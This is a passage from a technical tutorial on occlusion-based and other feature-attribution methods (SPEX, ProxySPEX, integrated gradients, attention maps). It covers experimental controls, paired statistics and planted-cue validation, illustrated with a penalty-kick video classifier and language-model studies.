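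SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and that each contains only a few parts. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, like those phones use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important combination produces its own pattern of rises and falls in the model's output across the masked runs, which SPEX decodes to identify the combination. The number of runs then grows with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas searching every group of up to five words would take a number of runs that grows with the fifth power of the length.

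The next table compares SPEX with LIME by how well each predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text.

| Input | Masked runs per text | R², LIME | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Passages with counting or arithmetic questions, 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
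| Same task, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Questions that combine several articles, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX was better in every row, by 0.05 to 0.24. Most of the benefit may come from pairs. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, separate effects scored 0.67, a method limited to single words and pairs scored 0.90, and SPEX scored 0.93. On the multi-article questions with 32 to 63 sentences, the method with pairs scored slightly higher than SPEX.

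Shapley values did very badly on this measure, with an R² as low as −17. This is weak evidence against them, since they are meant to divide up the output for the whole text, not to predict outputs for masked texts. The measure is also limited because random masks hide about half of the words. A high R² therefore means that a method describes the model's behaviour on badly damaged text, and the model may behave differently when only one word is missing.

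SPEX is wasteful for very short texts. Its standard setting requires about 16,000 runs on an input of 8 to 11 words, which has at most 2,048 possible masks, so trying every mask is simpler.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times to explain one answer takes too much compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold for equally accurate explanations. They noticed that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. If a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it tend to matter too. In two tasks, when they removed one member from an important combination, the rest was also listed as important more than 80% of the time.

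ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains a set of small decision trees to predict its output, with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before. Trees suit cues that depend on one another. For the penalty classifier, a tree could first split on whether the foot is visible and then, only if it isn't, put a lot of weight on the hips. The method then extracts the important interactions from the trees.

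Butler and colleagues tested it with 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for *n* parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO fit of separate effects, and the gap grew with more runs. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the speedup was smaller than the reduction in runs, at about three times for a small text model and five times for a larger image-and-text model.

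ProxySPEX does worse when a combination matters but its members have no effect on average. In a perfect double negative, for example, removing either word reverses the meaning, and removing both restores it. Each word's average effect over random masks is then zero, so the trees have no single word to start from. Masking one word at a time would show that both words matter.

### Spending a limited number of runs

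The best design depends on how many parts there are and whether the engineer expects duplicates.

| Design | Masks for *n* parts | Good for | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | *n* | Cues with no substitute | Duplicate cues |
| Pairs | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | Two cues that duplicate or depend on each other | Cues with two or more substitutes |
| Groups | One per group | Ruling out large areas cheaply | Which member matters, and substitutes outside the group |
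| Random | Any number | Many parts with unknown substitutes | Effects that cancel out on average, and rare combinations |
| All combinations | 2ⁿ | A complete answer for a few parts | Nothing among the chosen parts |

With six body parts, running 500 clips unmasked, with each single mask and with each of the 15 pairs of masks takes 11,000 runs. The same number of runs would cover all 64 combinations on only 171 clips, which would raise the standard error of each accuracy near 80% from about 1.8 to 3.1 points. Testing pairs on all 500 clips is better unless the experimenter suspects that three cues can replace one another. If 32,000 runs are feasible, she should test every combination on every clip.

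Dividing the run-up into ten intervals gives 60 units, and testing all 1,770 pairs would take 885,000 runs. It is more efficient to start with groups. She can hide each body part for the whole run-up, then pairs of body parts, and split up only the groups that affect the model's output. Natural groups are best, such as all the sentences that state the same fact, because hiding them together prevents one from substituting for another.

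Random masks, which hide several units at once, make better use of each run when there are many units. If each of 30,000 runs hides just one of 60 units, only 500 runs test any given unit. With random masks, all 30,000 runs help measure each unit's effect, because the unit is hidden in some and visible in the rest. The experimenter also has to choose how many units to hide. Hiding half of them in every run hides both members of any given pair in about 7,500 runs, but makes the pictures look very unnatural. Hiding a fifth makes the pictures look more normal, but hides both members of the pair in only about 1,200 runs.

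She should keep about a tenth of the masked runs out of the fit and use them to test it. If separate effects predict those runs well, she can stop. If they don't, she can add effects for pairs, or use ProxySPEX for a long text. When a fit points to a particular pair, she should confirm it directly by hiding neither part, each part alone, and both parts on 500 new clips, which takes only 2,000 runs.

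## Controls and statistics that show whether a result can be trusted

Hiding the kicking leg behind a grey oval lowered the penalty classifier's score by 14 points. The engineer has to rule out other reasons for the drop before she concludes that the classifier relies on the leg. She runs five controls, starting with the one that takes the least work, because a bad result on that one can make the rest pointless.

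| Control | Correct out of 500 | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked clips, saved with the same software as the masked ones | 400 | The mask caused errors that really come from re-saving the video |
| Every pixel grey | 250, with "left" as the answer every time | A cue produced "left" answers that the classifier gives by default |
| The same moving oval over other parts of the picture, averaged over five positions | 385 | The leg matters, when covering any area of that size does as much harm |
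| A thin grey outline of the oval, with the leg still visible | 395 | The missing leg caused an effect of the drawn shape |
| The leg mask on 500 new clips | 335, compared with 395 unmasked | A region matters, when it only stood out by luck |

The model still loses 3 points when the oval is moved elsewhere, so about 11 of the 14 points lost with the leg covered are specific to the leg. The moved oval has to match the original in size, shape and motion, and stay off the leg. Testing several positions is better than testing one, since a single position might cover another cue.

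Experiments on language models also need the fully masked control. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models asked for a class label often favour particular answers whatever the input. The unmasked baseline should also be run more than once, because a model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same input.

### Edits that leave the cue in place

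A sham edit changes how the input looks but removes no cue. The engineer needs one for the hips because replacing them with hips from other clips lowered accuracy by 7 points, while covering them with grey lowered it by only 1, and a visible seam might explain the difference. She separates the replacements by the direction of the kick they came from. Hips from a kick to the same side lower accuracy by 1 point, and hips from a kick to the other side lower it by 13. Both kinds of replacement leave a seam, so the seam itself has little effect on accuracy.

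In text, a sham edit changes the wording but keeps the suspected cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked why Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that defined a function with two parameters called "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30. Renaming alone did not explain the drop, because "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, still triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

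Without such a comparison, an experimenter can mistake ordinary instability in the model's output for the effect of a cue. Karvonen and colleagues mention, for example, a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt.

Matched replacements serve a similar purpose. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether language models that label texts use what they know about famous people. They paired each of 995 public figures with four matched control names, so that the texts would differ in little except the fame of the name. Deleting the famous name would have removed the fame but also left the person unnamed. All three models followed the text when it contradicted what they knew, but relied on their knowledge of the person when the text lacked the relevant evidence.

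### When random masks do as much harm

The August 2026 audit *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* shows why the random mask matters. Achara, Manickam and colleagues trained image classifiers on data where an irrelevant attribute strongly predicted the correct label. In the bird pictures, for example, 98% of the waterbirds in the training set had water behind them. They then used attribution scores to compare each classifier with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute, and marked some regions as relevant to the task and others as part of the shortcut.

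They divided each test picture into 256 squares and masked 32 of them, chosen from task regions, from shortcut regions or at random. They repeated the test with a finer grid of 3,136 squares. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over four trained models, for regions marked from groups of similar pictures.

| Pictures and network | Shortcut regions | Task regions | Random squares | Task regions, finer grid | Random squares, finer grid |
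|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 | −10.1 | −5.1 |
| Faces, transformer | −0.8 | −12.5 | −1.8 | −12.3 | −2.8 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | −5.1 | −9.5 |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −10.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 | −26.3 | −7.7 |
| Birds, transformer | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 | −19.6 | −5.2 |
| Tissue slides, ResNet-50 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −24.2 |
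| Tissue slides, transformer | −3.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −6.6 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −10.6 |
| Skin lesions, transformer | +0.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −2.5 |

On the coarser grid, masking task regions did more harm than random masking in nine of the ten rows. The exception was ResNet-50 on skin lesions. For ResNet-50 on tissue slides, the difference was only 0.3 points, while the harm from random masks had a standard deviation of 3.8 across the four trained models. On the finer grid, random masks did more harm in four of the ten rows.

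Achara and colleagues call their occlusion tests "not conclusive", because masks can make the pictures unlike the training data and because masking the input doesn't show which parts of the network a shortcut passes through. They suspect that the finer random masks make the pictures especially unfamiliar. This is plausible, since the random squares are scattered while the task regions probably lie closer together. Scattered black squares also did disproportionate harm in the layer-masking experiments. A control mask therefore needs to match the task mask in shape as well as area, which shifting the task mask to another part of the picture would achieve.

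Achara and colleagues set up the training data to encourage shortcuts, but masking the shortcut regions hardly changed accuracy in most rows of the table. The models may still have used those regions. The test sets had equal numbers of every combination of label and attribute, so the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer half the time. Masking it could correct some answers and spoil others, with little net effect on accuracy.

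### Comparing each clip with itself

The engineer runs every clip both masked and unmasked, so she can see these opposite changes. When the kicking leg is hidden, the model's predictions change from right to wrong on 90 clips and from wrong to right on 20.

| | Right with the leg hidden | Wrong with the leg hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Right unmasked** | 310 | 90 |
| **Wrong unmasked** | 20 | 80 |

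McNemar's test uses only the 110 clips that changed. If the mask made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. With *b* clips going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (90 − 20) / √110 = 6.7

Chance alone would give a value beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time, and a value beyond 6.7 less than once in a billion times. The net loss is 70 clips, or 14 points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where *n* is the number of clips. The standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 18 points. Treating the masked and unmasked runs as two unrelated sets of clips would have raised the standard error to 2.8 points.

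The strength of the evidence depends on how many clips changed in each direction, not only on the net loss. With the standing foot hidden, the model got 15 fewer clips right. If 20 clips became wrong and 5 became right, McNemar's test gives a *z* of 3.0, which is good evidence of a real effect. If 65 became wrong and 50 became right, *z* is only 1.4. An unpaired test would give 1.2 in both cases. A report should therefore give both counts. They also show when changes in opposite directions cancel out, which McNemar's test can't detect.

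When few clips change, the result can depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities to get a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. This p-value is often too large. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In one of their examples, eight children changed status after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070, and subtracting 8/256 gives a mid-p value of 0.039. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate did not exceed the intended 5% in any of the scenarios.

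To judge how precise the result is, the engineer can average the change in log-odds over the clips and calculate the standard error from the individual changes. The same approach suits language models that sample their answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by random sampling, which the experimenter can measure by rerunning each question, from noise caused by the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the sampling noise, and the experimenter can then detect much smaller effects by comparing the averages question by question.

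### Testing many regions

Masking six body parts in ten intervals gives 60 tests. If none of the masks has any effect, about three tests will still give a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/60, or 0.00083. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many weak effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the average share of false alarms among reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. The engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank *k*, that is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/60. She accepts that result and every result ranked before it.

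| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0042 |

If no later result passes either, she reports four regions, whereas the Bonferroni correction would have left two. For overlapping windows, a permutation test based on the largest value, like the one used for bubbles, is a good alternative.

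Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine this correction with a second test on separate data. A language model suggests surface patterns that might give away the label in a text dataset, such as a negation in the hypothesis. They keep only patterns that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on one part of the data and remain significant on another. They then edit each pattern out of some examples, trying to preserve the correct label, and measure how much the classifier's probability changes between the original and edited versions. On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, and BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A pattern that multiplied the odds of its label by about ten affected neither model.

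### Counting videos, not frames

Suppose the classifier also gives a prediction for each frame, and every clip has 25 frames. The 500 clips then yield 12,500 predictions, but frames from one clip show the same kicker and nearly the same movement. The effective number of independent frames is roughly

12,500 / (1 + (25 − 1)ρ)

where *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same clip. If *ρ* is 0.8, the frames carry about as much information as 619 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the standard error about 4.5 times too small.

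The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of *ρ*. The engineer draws 500 clips at random from her 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames and masked versions of each clip together. She recalculates the fall in accuracy, then repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If the same kickers appear in many clips, she should draw kickers instead of clips and include all of each kicker's clips.

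The same applies when she sets aside clips for a repeat. Achara and colleagues kept all tissue samples from each patient in the same part of the data. Their bird pictures were separated less cleanly, because some cut-out birds appeared in both training and test pictures, on the same or different backgrounds.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Suppose one penalty classifier scores 95% and another 60%, where chance is 50%. Hiding the leg lowers the first to 75% and the second to 52%. The stronger model loses 20 of its 45 points above chance, or 44%, while the weaker one loses 8 of its 10, or 80%. The stronger model's larger fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that it relies more on the leg. The 80% is also very uncertain. If the 8-point fall has a standard error of 2 points, anything from about 40% to 100% is plausible.

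A model near 100% can have the opposite problem, since it may lose a lot of evidence without changing an answer. Log-odds can reveal that loss. The engineer can also shorten the clips until both models score about 75% before applying the masks. Choosing only clips that both models get right is riskier because those answers can only get worse, so any disturbance will look harmful unless she runs the random mask on the same clips.

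Researchers can also be too quick to attribute a small gain to a ceiling effect. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT and RoBERTa to rely less on shortcuts and tested them on HANS, a set of inference questions where overlapping words mislead. BERT improved by 12.6 points and RoBERTa by 4.1, and they note that RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, had less room to improve. But BERT's errors fell by about 26% and RoBERTa's by only 16%, so the higher starting point doesn't explain the whole difference.

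### Planting a cue to test the method

A method can pass all these checks and still miss real cues. To test for this, an experimenter can train a model on a known shortcut and see whether the method finds it.

The model has to use the planted cue, which isn't guaranteed if the original input also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by assigning labels at random and then altering the pictures to match, for example by adding a watermark to one class. Only the alteration then predicts the label, so a model that reaches 95% accuracy must be using it. They trained 100 models this way on bird pictures, and about 70 passed 95%. A perfect attribution method would have given the altered region all of the attribution. The best of the five methods tested, SHAP (based on Shapley values), gave it 69% on average,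 although the region covered 40% of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues also planted a known cue in beer reviews by changing every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The model scored over 97%, yet the articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The researchers advise testing an analysis method on models with known cues before using it on the real model.

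Their design also shows that occlusion can miss a cue when the cue is the absence of something. If only kicks to the right have a watermark, the classifier can answer "left" because there is no watermark. Covering the empty corner then changes nothing, so the engineer has to add the watermark to see the effect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in X-rays and dog pictures. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

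Normal models were an essential control. On dog pictures with the tag, the researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't. A method can therefore highlight a planted cue because it is conspicuous, even when the model doesn't rely on it. The researchers also asked 200 people to use explanations to judge models. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

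The engineer can adapt both designs. She trains one classifier on clips with random labels, adding a small white square to the corner of every clip labeled "right". Covering the corner should reduce its accuracy to about 50%. She trains another on the real labels, with the square in the corner of randomly chosen clips. Covering the corner should hardly affect that classifier's accuracy. Since her real cues may be brief or duplicated, she should also try a square that appears for only 80 milliseconds and one that appears in two corners.

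Recent tests on language models use the same idea. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trained models on invented facts, so the researchers knew which training documents taught each fact. Methods for tracing an answer back to its documents did worse when several documents repeated the fact or when there were similar but irrelevant documents. The method in *UNMASK* found two shortcuts known from earlier work, word overlap and negation. It reported no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were words expressing sentiment. This shows that the edits themselves have little effect on the classifier. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores those words, because an edit that preserves a review's sentiment has to leave or replace some of the evidence for it.

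A method that fails on planted cues is not worth using, but success with them may not carry over to natural cues. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tools that read a language model's internal activations and had helped uncover planted behaviours in earlier studies. They asked an AI predictor to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a naturally occurring behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read the conversation alone. The researchers suggest that planted behaviours leave unusual traces unrelated to the prompt, while natural ones depend on some ordinary feature of the prompt.

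### What a report must state

- The question: availability or reliance, and whether anyone retrained the model.
- The exact model, the number of examples and where they came from.
- What each mask covered, when, and what replaced the hidden part.
- The output measured, the chance level and the answer to a fully masked input.
- Results for the unmasked input, equal-sized random masks and sham edits.
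- The number of answers that changed in each direction, with a confidence interval for the net effect.
- The unit of resampling, such as the video, patient or question.
- How many regions were tested, including those that showed nothing, and the correction used.
- Whether the result held on new examples and with a different replacement.
- Which planted cues the method found, which it missed and how often it raised a false alarm.
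- For written reasoning, where the text states the final answer, as Garcia recommends.

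## How occlusion compares with attribution methods

All these controls take many runs, so the engineer may wonder whether an attribution method could find the classifier's cues with less work. Occlusion maps and Shapley values are themselves attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by removing them. Covert and colleagues liken removal to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in a single respect. Researchers calculate gradients and attention maps without removing anything, using the network's internal numbers as it processes the whole input.

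### Scores from gradients

The gradient of the output *f* with respect to one input *x_i*, such as the brightness of a pixel, is

gradient = ∂f/∂x_i

A pixel's gradient measures how fast the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. If raising the brightness by 0.001 raises the confidence in "left" by 0.0005, the gradient is 0.5. One backward pass through the network, from the output to the input, gives the gradients for all the pixels.

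Gradient times input turns this slope into an estimate of what the pixel contributes:

gradient times input = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

This would equal the fall in the output from setting the pixel to zero if the slope stayed constant, but in a neural network the slope usually changes.

Integrated gradients allow for that. The experimenter picks a baseline x̄, often a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

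integrated gradient = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at x̄ + α(x − x̄)] dα

With a black baseline, the picture is black when α is 0, at half brightness when α is 0.5 and at full brightness when α is 1. The scores add up to the model's output for the real input minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Shapley values have it too.

Ancona and colleagues write single occlusion in almost the same form as integrated gradients. When an input is replaced with zero, its occlusion score equals its value times the average gradient as that input alone goes from zero to its real value. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, so the two methods can give very different scores when one input's effect depends on the others.

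The baseline can also hide a cue. If it is black, x_i − x̄_i is zero for every black pixel, so a kicker's black boots get a score of zero even if the classifier depends on them. Masking with black has the same problem because it leaves the boots unchanged. Repeating either test with another colour would reveal the problem.

### Where the methods agree and where they differ

Ancona and colleagues use two investments to show how a gradient differs from a contribution. An investor puts x₁ = $100,000 into the first and x₂ = $1,000 into the second, and will have 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

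This function is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and removing one investment lowers the output by the same amount whether or not the other is there. Every method except the plain gradient therefore gives $105,000 and $10,000. The methods give different results for two functions that are only slightly more complicated: min(1, a + b), which is a + b capped at 1, and a × b. In both, the inputs are a = 1 and b = 1, the baseline is 0 and the output is 1.

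| Function | Gradient | Gradient times input | Single occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ | 1.05 and 10 | 105,000 and 10,000 | 105,000 and 10,000 | 105,000 and 10,000 | 105,000 and 10,000 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| a × b | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In min(1, a + b), either input alone gives the maximum output of 1, so removing *a* doesn't change the output. A tiny change in *a* doesn't either, because the sum is well above 1. Along the line from the baseline, the output rises until *a* and *b* both reach ½ and then stays flat, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, averaging ½. The Shapley value of *a* is also ½, because *a* adds 1 if it comes before *b* and 0 if it comes after.

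If a model computes *a* × *b* and both inputs are 1, replacing either with 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each input a score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the output. The gradient for *a* equals *b*, which is 1 at the real input. Integrated gradients averages this gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it rises from 0 to 1, so *a* scores ½. The Shapley value for *a* is also ½, the average of the 0 it contributes when added first and the 1 it contributes when added second.

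Integrated gradients and Shapley values give two cues the same scores whether the cues duplicate each other or work only together. Single occlusion tells these cases apart, but it misses the duplicates completely. Hiding the inputs both separately and together detects both kinds of pair and distinguishes them, since the interaction is 1 for duplicates and −1 for cues that work only together.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always match. For a² × b at the same input, integrated gradients give ⅔ to *a* and ⅓ to *b*, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Shapley values use only the outputs with each input fully present or fully removed, whereas integrated gradients also depend on how the function behaves between those extremes.

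### Attention maps and where people look

An attention map comes from the calculation that transformers use to draw on other tokens. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *i* = exp(**q**·**k**_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(**q**·**k**_j / √d)

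where *d* is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. An attention map shows these weights, and therefore where this step of the calculation reads information from.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the sum, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. Later layers may also not use the information this layer passes on. Each layer has several attention heads that do this calculation separately, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention maps for every token.

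Sports scientists have the same difficulty with eye tracking. *Visual perception in fencing* (Hagemann, Schorer and colleagues, 2010) compared gaze with occlusion in one experiment. Its 62 participants were 15 of Germany's top fencers, 15 advanced fencers and 32 sport students with no fencing experience. They watched filmed attacks that stopped 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds before the weapon landed, then chose which of five places it would hit, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In some clips, a mask hid the attacker's head, the trunk and attacking arm, the upper legs or the lower legs.

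| Region hidden | Top fencers | Advanced fencers | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 57.2% | 55.5% | 41.6% |
| Trunk and attacking arm | 50.0% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Upper legs | 57.1% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| Lower legs | 54.5% | 52.8% | 40.4% |

When the trunk and arm were hidden, both groups of fencers lost about 6 points compared with the average for the other masks, while the novices lost almost nothing. The researchers used two kinds of mask, a moving black spot and an edit that replaced the body part with the background, and found no significant difference between them. That fits the idea that people, unlike many image classifiers, can treat a black spot as an object blocking their view.

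They also analysed the eye movements of 21 participants frame by frame. Hiding the opponent's trunk and weapon didn't hurt the novices' predictions, even though about half of their fixations fell there. On a gaze map, the trunk and weapon would have looked like the novices' main cues. Only six of the 21 participants were novices, so the comparison is rough.

The results also raise a problem for occlusion. When the trunk was hidden, the top fencers' fixations on the upper legs rose from 6% to 23%, and the advanced fencers' from 13% to 24%. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that occlusion experiments have underestimated the importance of hidden regions, because viewers switch to neighbouring ones. This shift may depend on the mask, which here covered a large area including the weapon. In *Gaze Behaviour of Skilled and Less-Skilled Karate Athletes*, hiding the pelvis or the rear leg had no significant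 effect on gaze.

A transformer's attention shifts when an experimenter blocks a word. If three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is blocked, the other two automatically rise to 0.75 and 0.25. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) propose running removal tests twice, once with attention recalculated for the altered text, which includes this compensation, and once with the original weights held fixed, which largely excludes it.

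### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Huang and Chan cite the best-known critical paper, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), for the point that the weights don't necessarily reflect each token's contribution. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports more favourable results. Removing the passages that an attention-based method picked out greatly lowered the log-probability of the response for two language models, on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets.

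Much of the disagreement may come from averaging attention over all of a model's heads, which mixes the useful ones with the rest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on the distances of his three field goals, while two others put theirs on apparently unrelated words. According to the paper, earlier attention-based methods identified the influential parts of a text accurately for some models and very inaccurately for others.

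Their method, AT2, keeps the heads separate:

score of a passage = Σ over heads of (learned coefficient of the head × its attention to the passage)

AT2 learns its coefficients by deleting random parts of the text in a set of training examples and measuring the effect on the model's response. It can then score a new text without any deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every text, and was several times more efficient. So attention can be a good guide to what a model uses, but the evidence for that comes from occlusion.

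### Checking that a map depends on the model

An attribution map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. An edge detector, for example, would outline the kicker neatly without using a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tests for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, describe the procedure and apply it layer by layer, starting from the output and comparing the new map with the original after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. A companion test randomizes the labels used in training.

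Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive gradients, produces sharp maps that are easy to read. It fails because those maps partly reconstruct the input image regardless of the model's weights.

Passing the check is necessary but proves little. An occlusion map is made from the model's outputs, so it will normally change when the weights do. The bias caused by an unfamiliar black square will change too, so a map that mostly shows this bias can still pass.

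### Scoring attributions by deletion

To compare methods, researchers usually remove the parts that each one ranks highest and see what happens to the output. The deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE is one example. An insertion score works the other way round: it starts from a blank input and restores the parts in order of importance, with higher being better. Tests on text often remove a fixed number of top-ranked parts. The top-*k* drop that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use is

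top-*k* drop = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without the *k* top-ranked parts)

These scores favour occlusion. The first step of a deletion test removes the part ranked first and measures the fall in the output, and single occlusion ranks parts by that same fall. If both use the same replacement and measure the same output, no other method can beat single occlusion at that step. The advantage shrinks as the test removes more parts. For the penalty classifier, single occlusion ranks the kicking leg first, the standing foot second and the hips last. Removing the leg and the foot causes a 17-point fall if their effects add up, but removing the foot and the hips causes an 18-point fall.

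Ancona and colleagues found this pattern on a picture of a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it further. To test this more broadly, they defined sensitivity-*n*, which requires the scores for every set of *n* inputs to add up to the fall in output caused by removing the whole set. They proved that none of the methods they studied, including single occlusion and integrated gradients, can meet this condition for every *n* unless the model behaves linearly.

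They then measured how close each method came to meeting the condition, using 100 random sets of each size per input and averaging over 1,000 inputs from each dataset. Single occlusion meets it by definition when *n* is 1, but its correlation with the real effects fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important inputs and integrated gradients for effects that depend on many inputs together.

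Deletion scores also share the faults of occlusion. If black squares push a classifier towards "crossword puzzle", a map that happens to highlight the places where they do this most will score well. A plain gradient may score poorly even though it measures small changes correctly, because the test removes things completely. Insertion starts from a blank input, which the penalty classifier already labels "left", so even a useless map can score well on kicks to the left.

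### Comparisons on language models

*ICE* shows how much the results depend on the way words are removed. In its example, a model gives a probability of 0.78 that "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" is positive, and 0.50 for an empty text. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. Keeping only those two words gives 0.72. This preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the evidence and beats 92% of random choices of words. If words from other texts fill the gaps, the same two words preserve only 39% and beat 68% of random choices.

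The study applied this test to attention and gradient scores for seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. It kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. When the other tokens were deleted, the top-scoring tokens beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Gradients account for 14 of those and attention for 4, although several were so close to 50% that chance could explain them. In the most extreme case, for one model and task, attention beat 86% of random sets with deletion but 43% with replacement words. Gradients beat about 84% and 83% for the same model and task, so attention isn't always the better of the two.

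*ICE* also compared its verdicts in 120 tests of written reasoning with those of a standard deletion score that doesn't use random sets. The two methods disagreed in 53 tests. In 49 of these, the standard score was favourable even though the chosen parts had not clearly beaten random ones.

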